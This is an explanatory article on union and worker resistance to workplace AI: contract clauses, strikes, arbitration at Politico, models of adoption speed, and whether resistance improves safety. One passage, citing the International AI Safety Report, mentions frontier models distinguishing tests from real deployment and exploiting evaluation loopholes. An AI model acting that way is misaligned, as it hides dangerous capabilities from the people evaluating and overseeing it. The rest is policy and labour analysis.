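# Organised worker resistance to AI: does it work as a safety brake?

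## What is organised worker resistance to AI, and when would it make people safer?

Organised worker resistance to AI is action that employees take together to stop, delay or put conditions on their employer's use of artificial intelligence. They mostly do this through trade unions, which bargain with employers on their members' behalf. Employers now use AI to help report the news, copy performers' voices and likenesses, and screen patients. Unions in all of these trades have objected to some part of this by bargaining, striking, filing legal complaints or asking legislators for help.

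Unions argue partly that resistance protects the public. They say a nurse or therapist who works beside a system sees its mistakes early, while an employer who has paid for the system has reasons not to look for them. A workforce that can refuse to use it would therefore protect patients and readers as well as itself. Critics argue that unions protect jobs, that they delay good systems along with bad ones, and that a system one hospital cannot use will go to another hospital. The dispute is over whether resistance works as a safety brake, meaning that it slows or stops a deployment and leaves people safer than they would otherwise have been.

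Safety in this debate can mean protection from two kinds of harm. The first comes from unreliable systems in ordinary use, such as a triage program that sends a suicidal caller to the back of the queue or a newsroom tool that invents a quotation. The second comes from the most powerful models and is large in scale, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. These need separate treatment because a nurse may be the person best placed to notice the triage program's error, but cannot tell from their work whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

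### The forms resistance takes

The basic tool is the collective agreement, or union contract, a binding deal between an employer and a union that sets pay, hours and conditions for a group of workers, usually for a few years. A union can bargain for clauses on AI as it would for clauses on overtime. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, workers won a clause requiring management to notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI systems, according to Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge As One Of Workers' Strongest AI Protections* (2026).

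A clause matters only if someone can enforce it. When workers believe the employer has broken the agreement, the union files a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, the grievance can go to arbitration, where a neutral person decides whether the employer broke the agreement. Unionised employees at the news organisation Politico took the rollout of AI reporting tools to arbitration, which led to the tools' removal.

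Workers can also strike. About 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care company, struck for one day in March 2026 over concerns that Kaiser was replacing therapists with AI. Kaiser called the claim false, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026). Lobbying reaches people whom no contract covers. American labour organisations, for example, back federal proposals to regulate workplace surveillance, AI systems that manage staff, and digital replicas of performers.

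Workers can refuse collectively without a contract or a picket line. If the radiologists in one department agreed to read every scan without the new software, that would be collective refusal, whatever the hospital's official policy. Individual non-use looks the same from the outside, but a radiologist who closes the software's window without reading it has coordinated with nobody, has made no demand, and may stop doing so next week. This is not organised resistance, though it can affect a patient just as much.

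A right to override is a worker's protected right to reject an AI system's recommendation on professional judgement. A union may win it for everybody, but each worker uses it individually, so whether it helps depends on how good that worker's judgement is. Workers can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does better, can lead to under-reliance. A right to override gives people a remedy when an employer insists on bad advice. It doesn't help when the worker believes the bad advice, and it makes it easier for a worker with algorithm aversion to reject good advice.

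Several European countries, including Germany, have works councils, which American workplaces mostly lack. A works council is a committee elected by a firm's employees, with legal rights to information, to consultation and, on some matters, to a veto. Its powers come from statute, so they do not depend on a union winning a contract. A works council can therefore ask how an AI system works before the firm introduces it, while an American union without a notice clause in its contract may not learn about the system until the day it is switched on.

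### Who is in a position to resist

Few workers in the United States belong to a union. Union members made up 10.0% of wage and salary workers in 2025, or 14.7 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). Collective agreements also covered 1.8 million workers who were not union members, so unions represented 16.5 million workers, or 11.2%. The membership rate was 20.1% in 1983, the first year with comparable data. The 2025 figures are averages over eleven months because the federal government shutdown prevented the October survey, and the Bureau warns against strict comparison with other years.

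Union membership is very uneven. It is 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. By industry, it is 17.8% in utilities and 13.6% in transport and warehousing, but only 1.3% in professional and technical services, 1.2% in insurance and 0.8% in finance. So if unions act as a brake on AI at all, they do so in schools, local government, power companies and parts of transport. An insurer that wants software to decide claims will rarely face a union. Few people who write software belong to a union either, which matters most for the most powerful models.

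Even a union contract may not mention AI. Allwork.Space reported in July 2026 that the NewsGuild-CWA, the main union of American journalists, counts roughly 85 to 90 agreements with some AI language.

### Motives and effects

Unions resist for several reasons at once, and these are hard to separate. Nurses at three private hospital systems in New York City went on strike in January 2026. Their union said the contracts that ended the strike included raises of more than 12% over three years, more staff, no cuts to health benefits, protection against workplace violence, and safeguards on the use of AI. *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026) reported these terms as one package. People outside the negotiations can't tell how much pay the nurses would have given up for the AI safeguards, or whether they gave up any.

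The Kaiser dispute is about both jobs and patient care. The National Union of Healthcare Workers' *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026) presented the strike as a response to technology that it said would replace members' work and lower standards of patient care. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the union has since asked for contract language that AI will not replace therapists and has complained to a state regulator. The complaint alleges that Kaiser's system for screening new mental health patients breaks California law because it relies on automated algorithms and unlicensed clerical staff. The contract demand is about jobs, while the complaint is about patients, although it would also create work for licensed therapists if it succeeded. Kaiser Permanente (2026), in a notice to its staff, denied any plan to replace clinicians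 and pointed to a 25% rise in the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California over five years. That figure addresses the charge about jobs but doesn't show whether the screening system sorts patients well.

A union's motive for a demand doesn't settle whether the demand makes people safer. Critics of unions tend to treat a job motive as proof that the safety talk is a pretext, and supporters tend to treat a safety motive as proof of a safety benefit. But a clause won purely to save jobs may keep an experienced person in place who catches an error the software would have let through, while one won out of sincere concern for patients may keep out a warning system that would have spotted a failing heart sooner than overstretched staff do. A rule that a human must review every output protects a job, but probably not much else, if the reviewer has eight seconds per case.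 Some demands have little bearing on public safety. Video game performers ended an 11-month strike centred on AI in July 2025 (The Star, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*, 2025). Consent to the use of a digital double matters a great deal to an actor's living, but cloning a voice for a game doesn't injure anyone.

Whether worker resistance counts as a safety brake depends on its effects. Workers' motives are useful mainly for predicting which systems they will oppose. A union that cares about jobs will fight hardest against systems that replace people, and those may not be the systems that fail.

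### A way to score the effects

Suppose employers propose a large number of AI systems. A share p of them is harmful, and each harmful system costs people L if it goes into use, after subtracting any good it does. The rest are useful, and each brings a gain of G. Resistance blocks a harmful system with probability s and a useful one with probability f. The value of resistance, averaged over all proposed systems, is then

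p·s·L − (1−p)·f·G

The left-hand term is the harm that resistance prevents, and the right-hand term is the benefit it blocks. The structure is the same as in medical screening, where s is the test's hit rate, f is its false-alarm rate, and p is how common the disease is. L and G have to be in the same unit. If the question is strictly about safety, G should cover only the injuries, errors and deaths that a useful system would have prevented. If it is about welfare in general, G also includes money and time.

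As an invented example, suppose that of 100 proposed systems, 20 would each do 3 units of harm and 80 would each do 1 unit of good. If resistance blocks 30% of each kind, it stops 6 harmful systems, preventing 18 units of harm, but also 24 useful ones, losing 24 units of good. People end up 6 units worse off than without resistance, even though its supporters can name six harmful systems it stopped.

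Now suppose workers block 60% of the harmful systems but only 15% of the useful ones. They stop 12 harmful systems, saving 36, and 12 useful ones, losing 12, for a net result of +24. The resistance is well worth having even though half of the systems it blocks are useful. This is selective resistance, which blocks a larger share of harmful systems than of useful ones.

Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even point. Resistance does more good than harm when s/f is greater than (1−p)·G divided by p·L, which in the example is 80/60, or about 1.33. Workers therefore only have to be about a third more likely to block a harmful system than a useful one, and the requirement falls as harm becomes more common or more severe. If the harm per harmful system were 5 instead of 3, blocking 30% of all systems, harmful or useful, would give a net benefit of 6.

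Blocking a system in one place may not keep it out of the world. Leakage is adoption that one workplace, firm or country blocks and that takes place in another instead. Write λ for the share of blocked systems that leak, and m for how much worse the harm is where they land. A value of m above 1 would fit a workplace with fewer staff to catch errors or nobody with the standing to report them. The value of resistance becomes

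p·s·L·(1−λm) − (1−p)·f·G·(1−λ)

Leakage reduces both the harm prevented and the benefit lost, because a useful system that moves elsewhere still benefits people there. If half of the blocked systems leak and do the same harm elsewhere, the selective case falls from +24 to +12. If they do double the harm elsewhere, that harm cancels all the harm prevented, leaving only the lost benefit of −6.

| Case | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net value |
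|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 30% of everything | 18 | 24 | −6 |
| Blocks 60% of harmful, 15% of useful | 36 | 12 | +24 |
| Same, half leaks | 18 | 6 | +12 |
| Same, half leaks, harm doubles where it lands | 0 | 6 | −6 |

When λ times m reaches 1, resistance cannot make people safer, however good the workers' judgement is. In the selective case with half of the systems leaking, resistance breaks even earlier, when the harm is about 1.7 times as large at the new site as at the old one.

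The same expression gives different results for the two kinds of safety. For ordinary unreliable systems, L is modest and the sign depends on selectivity. For large-scale danger, suppose that one system in 100 is harmful and does 1,000 units of harm. Blocking 30% of all systems then has an expected value of about +270, so it hardly matters whether workers can tell good systems from bad. But if 90% of the blocked systems move to places where the harm is a fifth greater, the value falls to about −27, and the result depends almost entirely on where the technology goes next.

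The expression leaves out several things. Resistance has drawbacks of its own. Marcelo and Peltz reported that the New York strike led hospitals to hire large numbers of temporary nurses during a demanding flu season and worried some of their most vulnerable patients. The threat of resistance may also improve systems that nobody blocks, if employers who expect resistance test more carefully beforehand, though this benefit would be very hard to measure. The expression also treats p as fixed, although employers who expect resistance may propose fewer systems of both kinds.

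### When delay helps

The calculations above assume that a blocked system is gone for good, but much resistance only delays it. Strikes end, contracts come up for renewal, and a negotiation may end with the tool in place six months late. If a triage program misjudges one caller in fifty and a clinic needs six months of complaints to find that out, delaying the program by a year only postpones those six months of misjudged callers. A delay reduces the harm from such a fault only if someone fixes it in the meantime. The fix could be a change to the software, training, extra staff or a rule about who checks the output.

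Suppose that the year of delay is long enough to repair half of the harmful systems, that the rest later do their full damage, and that a useful system loses a fifth of its lifetime gain by arriving late. Delaying the selective set is then worth 18 minus 2.4, or +15.6. Delaying 30% of everything is worth 9 minus 4.8, or +4.2, whereas banning the same systems scored −6. Delay therefore depends less on the workers' judgement than a ban does, but it depends on somebody using the time to make repairs. If nobody does, both delays are net losses.

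Repair also depends on people finding the fault while the system is idle, and some faults show only in use. A program may perform well on old patient files but badly with tired staff who have learned to click past its warnings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that the most powerful models have become harder to test reliably before release. Models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave society exposed.

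One economic argument for slower automation does not depend on safety. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that firms automate too fast because they ignore the effect on displaced workers, who eventually find other work but cannot borrow enough against their future earnings in the meantime. In a model fitted to the American economy, the best tax on automation lengthens its half-life (the time until the process is half complete) from 16 to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain 0.80% in welfare, other workers lose 0.19%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%, all measured as equivalent changes in consumption.

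That is a respectable reason for a union to slow automation, though the total gain is fairly small. The argument would hold just as well if every machine worked perfectly. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the displaced workers' gain with cash would take about $20,000 for the average worker. If a government paid it, much of this reason for delay would go away, but a faulty triage program would be just as dangerous.

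The safety argument comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

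In this model, a sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the current risk of disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot reverse, times the output it would forgo and the damage it would suffer from then on. The risk falls as time passes without a disaster, and the new technology's lead grows, so sectors switch one after another, the least dangerous first. With a 20% initial chance of disaster, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damages of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, adoption takes almost 60 years, because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay forgoes little when the long-run gains are so large. When damages are small, faster improvement calls for faster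 adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman present this as a first attempt, urge caution about its conclusions, and stress how little anyone knows about the true values. It applies only partly to the workplace. The damages they consider include mass unemployment as well as cyberattacks and disinformation, so they cover more than safety. The case for patience also depends on the use of a technology being hard to undo, as in their example of chatbots in secondary schools. A hospital that can quickly turn off a bad scheduling tool has little of this problem.

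Their account of private firms is more relevant to the dispute over unions. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early. Some also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where society would suffer most may be those where firms would suffer least. A uniform tax slows everyone but cannot change that order. A better policy can be to let low-damage sectors choose freely and hold back high-damage ones until the technology has a track record. Union strength matches this policy unevenly at best. Power and transport, where failures can hurt bystanders, are more unionised than most of the private sector, but finance and insurance have almost no unions. Unions did not form in any industry with the risks of AI in mind.

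That model assumes that learning comes with time alone, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover a harm only through real use, and that the more people use the system, the more likely they are to notice it. If adoption is reversible, learning is then a reason to adopt faster. In the earlier figures, a system brings a gain of 1, and a harmful one also does damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. If the employer decides only once, adoption is worth trying when the chance of harm is below 25%. If a trial period shows whether the system is harmful and the employer can then withdraw it, adoption is worth trying up to a chance of about 40%, because the employer keeps the good systems and stops the bad ones.

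Gans concludes that when adoption cannot be undone, a planner who expects the technology to be good should hold back somewhat, for the reason Acemoglu and Lensman give. A planner who expects it to be bad, and would otherwise have refused it, may still want a small trial to find out whether it is. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption in a few sectors might teach something, but leave the question for later work.

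The disagreement is therefore about a factual question, whether people can discover a given fault without using the system on anyone. Gans thinks laboratory-style testing suits things like drugs and building materials better than it suits AI whose effects depend on how people behave around it. Workplace systems are often of this second kind. If that is right, a workforce's most useful power may be getting a tool withdrawn after a few months, as at Politico, rather than keeping it out at the start. A working grievance procedure makes adoption easier to reverse, and so makes a trial safer to run. A blanket refusal prevents harm from the tool, but it also prevents people from discovering faults that appear only in use.

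Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They find that a regulator overseeing a firm that may know more than the regulator does, and cares less about harm to others, should cap how much the technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as information comes in. Of the rules they consider, this one has the best worst-case result, and it is the only rule with that result that the regulator would still want to follow later. They also argue that slow growth gives laws, institutions and safety research time to develop, and they assume that harm becomes harder to fix as the technology grows.

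A union contract resembles such a cap only loosely. A flat three-year ban stays fixed even if the evidence changes. A clause like the one at ZeniMax is closer to the cap because it forces a negotiation each time management wants a new system, so the union can loosen its terms after a good trial and tighten them after a bad one. But the regulator in the model sets the limit for society's benefit, whereas a union answers to its members.

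## What do union contracts require of employers who deploy AI?

Unions rarely bargain for a complete ban on AI. American dockworkers, who have fought automated equipment for years, are an exception. The talks that began in mid-2025 between the Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild and McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, are more typical. Nobody in those talks pushed for a complete ban, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, even though McClatchy was introducing AI while cutting staff. Most AI clauses let the employer use the technology on certain conditions, which vary greatly in how much they could help anyone outside the workplace.

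| Clause | What the employer must do | Whom it is likely to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the union before a system goes into use | Workers; the public only if somebody then tests the system or objects |
| Bargaining | Negotiate over the system or its effects | Depends on what the union asks for |
| Human review | Have a person check the output before anyone relies on it | The public, and the reviewer's job |
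| Right to override | Accept a worker's rejection of the system's advice | The public, when the worker is right |
| Consent | Ask before copying a voice or face, or putting a name on AI output | Workers |
| Limits on monitoring | Restrict what software records about staff and how managers use it | Workers |
| Job protection | Refrain from replacing staff, or retrain and compensate them | Workers; the public where the person kept on would have caught errors |

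### Notice and bargaining

According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), its contract with Microsoft requires the company to notify the union when AI "impacts work performed by bargaining-unit employees", meaning the workers the contract covers. If Microsoft gave customers a faulty chatbot, the clause would not apply unless the chatbot changed those workers' duties, even if it misled many customers.

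ZeniMax's clause is stronger because management must negotiate as well. The union can use that negotiation to ask for a trial period or test results, which would bear on reliability, or only for severance pay.

Some contracts require only discussion. Technology workers at the New York Times struck for eight days and won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks. Members could use it to report a tool's mistakes, but it cannot make management act on them.

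Unions also rely on older clauses about new technology in general. McClatchy's "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences. Unions at the Miami Herald, Sacramento Bee, Kansas City Star and Idaho Statesman, along with a guild representing several newsrooms in Washington State, filed grievances over it. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), they argue that McClatchy broke provisions requiring advance notice of major technological changes. The grievances are therefore about whether the company told the unions in time. With timely notice, McClatchy could have used the same tool to produce the same summaries, whether or not they were accurate.

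### Human review

The journalists' contract at MinnPost, a non-profit news site in Minnesota, requires a human to edit and fact-check all AI-generated content before publication, Nieman Lab reported. The contract also requires MinnPost to follow the AI guidelines of the Associated Press and the Society of Professional Journalists. The clause guarantees some work for editors but is mainly about accuracy.

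Other newsroom clauses limit how much AI is used or require the company to disclose it. At the New Republic, a political magazine, journalists may use generative AI as "a complementary tool in editorial work" but not "as a primary tool for creation". This limits how much of the writing AI does but doesn't specify who checks it. A reporter could ask a chatbot for background and copy a false quotation from its answer without breaching the contract. The agreement at Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, requires the company to "clearly identify" material that AI helped to create as "AI-Generated Content". The label warns readers to be careful but doesn't remove errors.

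The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not write stories or interview sources. Its journalists picketed the paper anyway in September 2026 because the promise did not cover other jobs, such as copy editors and photographers, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). Though the complaint appears to be purely about jobs, a clause protecting copy editors might do more for accuracy than the promise about who writes stories, because copy editors are employed to find mistakes.

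Lisa Kresge, who studies technology clauses at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told the news organisation Technical.ly that some contracts require human oversight of decisions about safety or discipline. Some also guarantee that employees won't be blamed for a system's errors. This guarantee makes it easier for workers to report faults, but it may also give them less reason to look for faults, which matters if those workers are also supposed to be the human reviewers.

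### Consent, monitoring and jobs

Newsroom consent clauses often concern bylines. At the Sacramento Bee, whose journalists ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, reporters withhold their names from stories that McClatchy's tool has repackaged, and the byline names an editor and discloses the AI. At the Centre Daily Times, a non-union McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, the reporter's name stays on, next to a note that AI helped produce the piece. McClatchy's chief of staff for local news has said the company will use reporters' names wherever a contract does not forbid it. The Sacramento clause matters to reporters who have promised grieving families careful treatment. But the company runs the same tool at both papers, so the risk of a garbled summary is about the same.

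Limits on monitoring cover tools that track staff, such as cameras in lorry cabs and programs that log keystrokes. The Canadian Union of Public Employees wants to bar employers from using facial or emotional recognition. These demands are mostly about privacy and pressure, whereas a right to correct the data, or to dispute a decision based on it, addresses software errors that harm the workers themselves. A driver whom a camera wrongly marks as distracted has as much interest in its accuracy as a patient has in that of a triage program.

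Clauses that protect jobs are the easiest to write and to check. Under its union contract, The New Republic may not use AI to lay off workers in the bargaining unit, cut their pay or fill vacancies. Weaker clauses elsewhere provide for a transfer with training, or for better severance terms. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* gave limits on surveillance and protections against displacement as examples of what unions had already won. Both mainly protect workers. The institute is a think tank sympathetic to unions, so it had good reason to mention gains for the public if examples had been easy to find.

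### The New York nurses' strike

Hospital contracts bear more directly on public safety. On 12 January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems in New York City. Their union called it the largest and longest nurses' strike in the city's history. About 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, ratified new contracts between 9 and 11 February and returned to work on 14 February, according to *Victory* (2026), a statement by the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). The 4,200 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal from mediators, as Marcelo and Peltz reported, and reached a separate tentative deal on 19 February.

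The three hospital systems agreed to different terms on AI. Under the settlement, Montefiore's nurses "can use their clinical judgment to override AI-generated patient care decisions", according to *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike*, from the radio programme Armstrong & Getty. Mount Sinai agreed to notify the union before it introduces technology that affects nursing practice. The union announced the first AI safeguards in NewYork-Presbyterian nurses' contracts but did not describe them.

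Of the terms made public, only Montefiore's changes what can happen at a bedside. If software recommends moving a patient out of intensive care but the nurse has just seen that patient struggle to breathe, the contract now lets the nurse refuse the recommendation. How much this helps in practice depends on details such as whether the nurse must write a justification mid-shift and whether a manager may count refusals in an appraisal. It doesn't help when nurses never see a recommendation, as when software decides the order in which patients come up from the emergency department.

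Mount Sinai's clause could in principle catch that second kind of system, because the union would hear about it beforehand. The union would then have to persuade the hospital to change the system.

The strike was expensive for the hospitals too, which reportedly spent around $100 million on temporary staff.

### Hollywood from 2023 to 2026

The film and television unions have the longest record of bargaining over generative AI, having now done so twice. The Writers Guild of America struck for almost five months in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot make writers use AI and must tell them when material they are given came from AI. The 2023 agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, set consent rules for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. The directors' union settled for a side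 letter on AI.

Each agreement came up for renewal in 2026. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, describes the changes. The performers' agreement now has much more detailed rules on replicas, covering consent, payment, transfer to other companies, file security and the use of minors' likenesses. It also sets up a bargaining process for producers who want to use a synthetic performer, a character that AI generates from scratch, in a human role that a person would otherwise play.

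The writers' guild focused on getting information from studios. Its 2023 contract did not settle whether scripts could be used to train AI, but reserved the guild's right to object. The 2026 agreement requires a studio to notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts to another company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. The guild can then discuss the licence and payment for it. The guild and studios also continue to meet regularly about how studios use AI and plan to use it. Directors gained firmer authority over AI-generated footage, and their employers must disclose AI use and training licences and pay for a skills programme.

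Almost all of this concerns livelihoods and creative control. The rules on securing replica files are a partial exception, since a thief could use a stolen copy of an actor's voice to defraud people outside the film industry. Otherwise the Hollywood agreements matter here mainly as evidence that unions can revise their terms. Three years after the first round, each of the three had added rules on problems that its 2023 terms covered thinly or left open.

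### How common the clauses are

Nobody knows how many workers these clauses cover, as Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a professor of government at Columbia University, points out in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The best substitute so far is the report's survey of 1,634 American union members in early 2025, which asked whether their contracts dealt with electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers. About 38% reported at least one such provision. Notice was the most common, at 23%, while 18% reported that the employer had to explain how it would use the data and 12% reported a right to correct the data. Another 42% did not know whether their contract had any of these provisions.

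If those answers were accurate, about 5.6 million people would have such a clause, which is 38% of the country's 14.7 million union members and just under 4% of wage and salary workers. The true figure could be higher, since some of the members who didn't know probably have a clause, or lower, since others may misremember. The question also covered only software that watches or manages staff, which excludes tools such as a hospital's diagnostic software.

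Surprisingly, members with older contracts were more likely to report a provision. Of those whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported one, against 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Many of these clauses therefore predate the current wave of AI, and unions were not simply adding them faster as the technology improved. Across the nine industries that Hertel-Fernandez could compare, clauses were no more common where tracking was heavier, and if anything were less common.

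*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) inventories provisions from more than 175 union agreements, after a review of more than 500. The inventory covers workplace technology in general and includes long-standing provisions. It is a guide to what unions have tried, not a sample survey, so it does not show that a third of American contracts deal with AI.

The trend is clearer for journalists. The NewsGuild first reported more than three dozen contracts with AI language, its parent union later put the number at 58, and by July 2026 it was roughly 85 to 90. The number of contracts is still a poor measure of how many workers they cover. The union at the Democrat & Chronicle, a newspaper in Rochester, New York, has 25 members, while the three New York hospital settlements apply to nearly 15,000 nurses.

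Outside journalism and film, union contracts with AI protections are scattered but increasing. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections on AI in a new contract in autumn 2026, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes union deals for financial workers in Ireland, communications workers in Italy and members of a public service union in Pennsylvania. Where works councils exist, they also sign their own agreements.

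### What happens when an employer ignores the clause, or refuses it

A right to notice does not let workers veto a tool. About a quarter of the members in Hertel-Fernandez's survey said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but had no meaningful say over technology at work, and notice without bargaining would leave a workforce in the same position. The Partnership on AI drew a similar lesson from the Italian case, that the union might be unable to stop a tool but could take part in governing it.

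When an employer breaks a clause, the remedy usually comes late. American workers must usually follow an instruction they object to and file a grievance afterwards, unless it puts them in immediate danger. Arbitration at Politico led to the removal of the disputed tools, but money is a more common remedy. In February 2026 an arbitrator awarded nearly $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. Short-staffing can be checked by counting the nurses on a shift, but it is much harder to prove that a nurse had no fair chance to override a program. Even a successful claim would only compensate the nurse, two years after the patient was treated.

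Many employers refuse these terms or dilute them. Digiday followed a contract proposal that Gannett, another newspaper chain, sent to the union at the Democrat & Chronicle. A draft of 11 April allowed AI content that was "supplementary to local news reporting and is not a replacement for it". A draft of 24 April dropped that qualification and added that the company could modify its ethical policies on AI "from time to time". If the union had signed the second draft, its contract would have been included in any count of contracts with AI language, but it would have given workers hardly any protection.

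Ontario hospital workers cannot legally strike, so if bargaining fails, a neutral board writes the terms of the new agreement through interest arbitration. In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked such a board to require hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The case covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals. The three arbitrators rejected the proposal on 17 August, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). They saw no need to change the agreement's existing article on technological change because they considered its wording broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

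The union did not win a rule written for AI, but it got a ruling that an existing article applies. That could be useful, because a hospital that brings in AI without following the article will find it hard to argue that the article doesn't cover AI. The award does not automatically require hospitals to report every planned use. It also came so late that the two-year agreement it completed, which began in April 2025, had less than eight months left.

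### The employers' case

Employers who resist AI clauses often accept the rule itself but object to putting it in a contract. The New York Times already forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review. When its journalists asked for that rule in their contract in April 2026, management declined, arguing that a changing technology calls for flexibility. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom whose staff struck for a day that month, took the same view. Its chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, told CJR that multi-year commitments were unwise because it was too soon to know where the tools would end up.

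They have a point, because AI changes a great deal within the life of a three-year contract, and a clause that names particular uses can outlast the reason for it. Suppose a newsroom wants to publish every story in Spanish, using a translation system that now makes fewer mistakes than the freelancers it used to hire. A clause like MinnPost's would still require a person to edit and check each translation. If the newsroom couldn't afford that, the clause would block a useful system and Spanish-speaking readers would get no translations. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that union efforts to limit productivity gains from AI will slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should press Congress for better help for displaced workers.

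But the objection is much weaker against some clauses than others. A duty to give notice or to negotiate, like the one at ZeniMax, does not name any technology, so it can't go out of date. A right to override does not block a tool, and a nurse can use the right less as the tool improves. MinnPost relies on outside guidelines, which the Associated Press can revise without reopening anybody's contract. Gannett's draft was flexible too, but it left the revising to Gannett, an arrangement that also suits an employer who wants to drop a safeguard because it has become expensive.

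Journalists at McClatchy newspapers in Washington and Idaho struck in the spring, then ratified a three-year contract that includes protections against generative AI, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026).

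## Have workers' objections stopped AI systems that did not work?

Journalists at Politico, an American political news outlet, have the best claim to have stopped AI products that did not work, though it took them 21 months. Nurses have raised similar objections for years, but it is much harder to tell whether theirs changed anything.

### Politico's two AI products

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, who belong to the NewsGuild's PEN Guild unit, ratified their first contract in 2024. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would "substantively materially impact job duties" or could lead to layoffs, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

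The first product, Live Summaries, posted AI-written updates on Politico's homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate on 1 October. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union alleged that Politico quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual corrections process. The union dates its first grievance to August 2024, which would mean Politico used the feature again at the debate while a complaint was pending.

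The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its expensive service for lobbyists and other professionals. A subscriber could ask about a policy subject and get a report of about 500 words that no editor had seen. The reports drew on Politico's archive and included a headline and citations to journalists' work.

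According to *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), staff tested Politico's AI tool by asking about organisations that do not exist. The tool reported that the "Basket Weavers Guild" was lobbying Congress on data privacy and that the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" supported a bill on taxing tips. In another report, the tool described the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, as something that might still happen, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and Politico had broken the news months in advance.

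Trick questions can show that a tool will invent facts, but not how often it would mislead a subscriber who asked about a real lobby group. Nobody has published an error rate for either product. Politico told Tani that subscribers had requested a customisable summary more than any other feature and were thrilled with the early results, and that the tool was a work in progress. Before any arbitrator had heard the case, the journalists' complaints led Politico's product team to correct some of the tool's errors, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

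At the hearing on 11 July 2025, management argued that its AI experiments did not have to meet the editorial standards in the contract, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, citing a Nieman Lab story on the transcript. The oversight clause covers AI that assists with newsgathering, which it defines to include collecting and organising information. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom", and said of its output, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article", according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. The distinction makes some sense inside a company, where a product team and a news desk answer to different people, but a subscriber who receives a report under Politico's brand, citing its reporters, has much less reason to draw it.

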